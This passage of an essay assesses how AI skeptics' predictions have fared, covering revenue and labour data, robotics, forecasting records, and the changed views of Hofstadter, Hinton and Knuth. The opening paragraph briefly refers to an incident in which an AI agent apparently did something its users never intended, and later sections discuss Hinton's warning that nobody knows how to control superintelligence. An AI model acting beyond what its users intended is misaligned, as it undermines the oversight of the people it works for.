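Lanier would hold the companies and the testers responsible, and he would be right. A badly maintained chainsaw can also do damage its owner never intended, but it doesn't choose something new to cut. The tool view accounts for what happens when a tool breaks, but people who use an agent also have to ask what it might do when it works. One incident is enough to show that "just a tool" is a poor basis for deciding how closely to watch an agent, though we can't infer from it how common such behavior is or whether the model had anything that deserves to be called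 a purpose.

### A hundred billion dollars in an ordinary economy

Kelly, Brooks and O'Reilly all expected organizations to adopt AI slowly. Kelly thought they would need five to ten years to absorb the AI that existed in 2024, and Brooks thought the economy would take fifty years or more to change.

AI has gained users and revenue very fast. More than a billion people use it. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. In September, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at about $65 billion a year. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for its aggressive assumptions, had projected a rate of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company that month.

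The wider economy shows much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had risen 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Unemployment was 4.0 percent that month, according to HRD America. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million total US layoffs in an ordinary month. The count could be too high or too low, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway or keep quiet about cuts that AI did cause.

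Young workers may be the exception. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

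The two sets of figures are compatible, because $100 billion is enormous for two companies but only about 0.3 percent of American GDP. Todd estimates that people were doing 5.7 percent of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. If AI saves a third of the time on those tasks, which is an invented figure, total working time falls by 1.9 percent. Over the three years after ChatGPT came out, that is about 0.6 percent a year, which is hard to detect in statistics that vary by more than that for other reasons.

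The skeptics have been right about the economy so far, but wrong if they expected people to be slow to try AI or to pay for it. Four years is too short to test Brooks's fifty-year timeline. If the share of tasks rises from 6 percent to 40 percent, the effect will be easy to see.

AI laboratories have adopted AI fastest. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers use coding agents all day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than other teams' in the company. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. The obstacles that slow adoption at banks and hospitals have therefore done little to slow it at the laboratories, where an intelligence explosion would have to start.

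### Hands, wheels and unfamiliar kitchens

Brooks has argued for most of his career that physical skill is the hard part of AI, and Kelly now says something similar about world sense. Their arguments led people to expect that machines would still struggle with ordinary household jobs long after becoming good at talking.

Robots work reliably in places that people have arranged around them. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, most of them moving goods along known routes. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. They did only one task there, which was to load a few kinds of part into the same machine each time.

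Driving is the big exception to the rule that robots need places arranged for them. Waymo's cars gave about 15 million rides in 2025, on public streets full of cyclists, roadworks and double-parked vans. The cars have remote helpers, stay in areas the company has mapped, and have the advantage of not needing to handle objects. But engineers still took decades to automate a physical skill that people learn in weeks. Brooks expected a taxi service like this in the 2030s, so he has sometimes been too pessimistic about machines in the physical world.

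Homes are harder for robots. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen before. This was an advance, since most earlier robots had worked only in rooms like the ones they trained in, but the robots often failed. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home humanoid, and it planned to have people operate the robot remotely for chores it couldn't yet do alone. This evidence fits Brooks's reviews of January and July 2026, in which he found no robot that could deliver packages indoors or give elderly people general help.

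Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to get a computer to match an adult on an intelligence test, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In 2026 the contrast became extreme, as AI settled famous mathematical problems while a humanoid that could reliably load a stranger's dishwasher was still a goal. Of the six arguments, this one has held up best. It describes how far robots lag today but gives little idea of how fast they will catch up, since companies have only recently begun to collect data for robots on the scale that language models needed.

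### What the forecasters missed

In a review published in October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including his own. He found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the advances they promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months would have done well.

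Todd's own misses were large, although he was more bullish than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year early. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 percent horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. Todd explained that progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many others probably went wrong for the same reason.

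Some forecasters did better than this suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey predictions for that year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on software repair and on simple computer use, where they expected 60 percent and AI reached 72.6. They missed badly only on a test of hacking, where they expected 62 percent and AI reached 82. Forecasts made one year ahead on familiar tests were mostly accurate, and the errors grew when people forecast further ahead.

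Todd's review bears most directly on Kelly's claim about exponential growth, because the forecasters failed to trust steady doubling. The scores in mathematics and programming also count against the idea that a general model must be mediocre. The solved problems weaken the argument about thinkism, but only in fields where thinking is enough. On adoption, revenue beat the forecasts, but Todd and most of the others correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

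He scored no forecasts about robots, and no forecast could test Lanier's view of what AI is. Most of the forecasts he scored were about things that are easy to count, such as test results and revenue. AI has also improved fastest on tests that a computer can mark, partly because companies can train models on similar ones. A review of forecasts about how well AI would run a hospital ward or manage a difficult colleague might have found that people expected too much.

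## Why did other skeptics of their generation change their minds?

Several older scientists outside the Wired circle had also thought human-level AI was far away, and a few have since said they were wrong. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said so in 2023, within months of GPT-4's release. The computer scientist Donald Knuth revised his views more modestly in 2026. All three explained what had surprised them.

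### Hofstadter's shrinking centuries

Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which argued that lifeless parts could give rise to a self through self-reference. In his account, a brain builds a model of itself, and the resulting loop is what each of us calls "I". He believed a machine could do this too. But he had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he thought it would take hundreds of years to make anything so rigid behave like a mind.

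Hofstadter predicted in the book that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, but it could only play chess. A performance at the Eastman School of Music upset Hofstadter more. A pianist played one mazurka by Chopin and one by a program called EMI, and many of the faculty mistook the program's piece for Chopin's.

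On 1 April 2000 Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" According to Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, the speakers included Kurzweil and Moravec, who had both just published books predicting machines of this kind. Kelly spoke too. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* he recalled that "The question was serious", and he answered it one word at a time, starting from the end. Hofstadter apparently invited nobody who thought intelligence requires a biological brain, so the panel could focus on when such machines might come and what they would mean for people.

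AI frightened Hofstadter long before ChatGPT. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he was "terrified" and had been "dead wrong" about chess. His former doctoral student Melanie Mitchell was there, and the LessWrong thread *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces her account. She thought he mainly feared that AI would show human creativity to be a bag of tricks.

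Hofstadter still thought little of language models in 2022. In an essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he described "the hollowness behind the scenes" in GPT-3. When he and a colleague asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave them a time.

A year later Hofstadter told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that "everything that I used to believe was the case is being overturned." Chatbots still made absurd mistakes, but most of what they wrote was now coherent. He thought AI could conceivably destroy humanity. Even if it didn't, he expected it to become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. Part of him expected this in five years, part in twenty, and part had no idea.

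He was also surprised by how the models work. Signals in a language model travel in one direction, from the input through the layers to the next word, and he "would never have thought" that deep thinking could come from such a network. In 2002 he had written that he did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from anything with an architecture far simpler than a brain's. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) makes a similar point about the book, writing that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, and that nobody had to build in self-reference to achieve this.

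Hofstadter may have conceded more than he needed to. A model adds each word it produces to its input before generating the next, which creates a loop through the text. Models that write out pages of reasoning before they answer use this loop heavily. Aaronson doesn't count it as self-reference, and it is much cruder than the loops Hofstadter had in mind.

Hofstadter's changes to the title of one essay show how his sense of timing shifted. Around 1993 he called it "Who will be we, in 2493?", asking whether our machine successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date to 2093. In June 2025 he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he was wondering about 2033, just eight years away. He called a Singularity "very possible" and said he was very frightened.

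Hofstadter has not concluded that chatbots are people. In an undated letter that Marcus printed in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he answered a reader who had sent him chatbot writings about machine consciousness. He found nothing in them "that resembles genuine reflection, genuine thinking". Being an "I", he wrote, involves experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and the fear of death. In 2023 he had been more willing to see some thinking in these systems, because their words matched the world so consistently. The letter concerns only that kind of chatbot writing, however, and his fear never depended on whether machines have an inner life, since a system could surpass people without one.

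### Hinton and the copies that share what they learn

Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI and worked at Google for a decade, was skeptical only about how soon machines would surpass people in general. In 2015 he told The New Yorker's Raffi Khatchadourian that it would happen "no sooner than 2070". In May 2023 he told The New York Times that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He was never skeptical of neural networks themselves. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ plenty of them.

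In interviews that spring, he gave two main reasons. The first was that digital systems can share what they learn. A company can run a thousand copies of a network on different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so every copy gains from what the others learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry very little information by comparison. The second was that GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person knows, even though the largest language models had perhaps one trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does.

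The first reason is strong, but the second depends on what one measures. A language model stores more knowledge per connection than a human brain does, but it trains on thousands of times more words than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime, so people learn far more from each example.

*‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton, at the lectures held in his name in Toronto in November 2026, told the audience that he and his colleagues had assumed it would be a good thing for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He now says that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He also said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things."

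Hinton already had doubts about control in 2015, when he told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. He made nearly the same remark in Toronto, saying that nature offers few examples of such control. So although he now describes his old outlook as optimistic, the belief that clearly changed in 2023 was about how soon superintelligence would arrive.

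According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton said in October that AI can't be stopped and is too valuable for people to refuse. He wants developers to prove that an advanced system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must, and thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare. Kelly, by contrast, wants to wait for evidence of harm before making rules.

*AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) summarizes a Guardian interview in which Hinton warned of a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. On 20 November he told Kennedy that people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026).

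### Knuth's open problem

Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, asked ChatGPT 20 questions in April 2023. It invented chapters for a Leon Uris novel, and he concluded that it was good at faking answers, according to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*.

Knuth reacted differently in February 2026. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) begins "Shock! Shock!" and explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem can be pictured as a city with *m* × *m* × *m* intersections. Three one-way streets leave each intersection, one in each direction, and a street that runs off the edge comes back on the opposite side. The task is to find three round trips that each visit every intersection once and together use every street exactly once. For *m* = 3, there are 27 intersections and 81 streets, so each trip uses 27 streets.

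Knuth had solved that case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every size from 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule. Stappers gave the problem to Claude. On its 31st attempt, after about an hour, it found a rule for odd sizes. Stappers checked the rule for every odd size up to 101, and Knuth then proved that it works for all odd sizes. Claude got stuck on even sizes, but within days GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof for even sizes from 8 upward.

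The evidence was unusually good because the problem was open, so Claude couldn't have copied the answer, and Knuth could check it himself. Stappers did have to restart Claude after errors and keep reminding it to record its progress. But Claude found a correct rule that Knuth and Stappers had failed to find, and Knuth's 2023 view that a chatbot produces only a convincing imitation of an answer can't explain that. Brooks says much the same about chatbots as Knuth did then.

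Knuth wrote that he would "have to revise my opinions" about generative AI "one of these days." He didn't say what his new opinions would be, and he didn't discuss superintelligence or extinction in the paper, so it documents only a change of mind about what generative AI can do.

### What a capable machine can refute

All three men gave up beliefs about what machines could do, how they would do it, or when. A working machine can prove such a belief wrong, and partial progress can make it less likely.

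Other beliefs are about terminology. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, match faces and write text, and no test score could show that these belong together. Bender also objects that the label makes people imagine a single technology that can do all these things. Progress does affect this second objection, because general models now do several of them.

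Testing claims about who profits from AI, such as Lanier's, would require looking at contracts and payments rather than at what the machines can do.

A belief that no machine capability could disprove may still be true. But we can't use it to predict what machines will be unable to do, so it is a poor reason to feel safe.

### Who revised and who did not

How closely people worked with AI affected the arguments they gave, but it doesn't predict which side they took. Hinton changed his mind for reasons that drew on a detailed knowledge of how networks learn. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had worked on the same methods. Bengio joined him in warning about AI in 2023, but LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that such fears were "complete B.S." Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf that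 superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026). Hofstadter changed his mind even though he knew so little about how language models are designed that their design astonished him.

Hofstadter and Mitchell are a closer comparison, since he supervised her doctorate and both study how minds form concepts and analogies. In 2014 Mitchell thought human-level AI would not arrive within a century. Hofstadter became convinced that AI was overtaking people, but Mitchell did not. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she explains why AI doesn't think or reason as humans do. She may be right, but AI that thinks differently, like Kelly's alien minds, doesn't necessarily think less well.

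Hofstadter changed his mind even though he had committed himself in a famous book and said he would once have staked his life on its prediction about music. Brooks has published more predictions with specific dates than anyone else discussed here, and has admitted several mistakes. Public commitment might make it harder to back down, but perhaps specific commitments are easier to abandon than vague ones because everyone can see when they fail. These cases are too few to establish that.

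Commercial interest is hard to assess too. Hinton left Google in 2023 because he was worried about AI, as The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* describes, and said he wanted to speak freely. LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the danger. Both cases suggest that employers can influence what people say in public. But Jordan works for a French public research institute, and Bender and Mitchell are academics, so working for an AI company can't explain their views. The heads of AI companies have also warned about extinction while raising money. Commercial interest explains very little if it can account for both warnings and reassurance.

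People may also have revised their views where they were wrong and kept them where they were right. Those who revised in 2023 have been more accurate about timing so far, since progress has been much faster than most forecasters expected. Brooks had less reason to revise his views on robots. Nobody can yet settle who is right about extinction. Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that he still thinks the fears are mistaken.

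The explanation that best fits Hofstadter and Hinton is that they had few reasons for staying calm. Suppose Ann and Raj are both 90 percent sure that superintelligence is at least a century away. Ann has no other reason to feel safe, so she puts the danger this century at 10 percent. Raj has two more reasons, unrelated to the first or to each other, and is 90 percent sure of each. Any one of the three would be enough to keep people safe, so he puts the danger at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. After GPT-4 comes out, both are only 30 percent sure that superintelligence is that far off. Ann's estimate of the danger rises to 70 percent, and Raj's to 0.7 percent.

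Hofstadter and Hinton were in roughly Ann's position. Both already accepted that machines could become more intelligent than people, and neither had a strong argument that people would stay in charge if that happened. Kelly is more like Raj, because he also relies on the slowness of experiments and on people's will to survive. Those reasons can justify his calm only if they are good and don't all fail together. Since ChatGPT, Brooks has based his reassurances almost entirely on superintelligence being far off, so of the five he would have the most to reconsider if he came to expect it soon.
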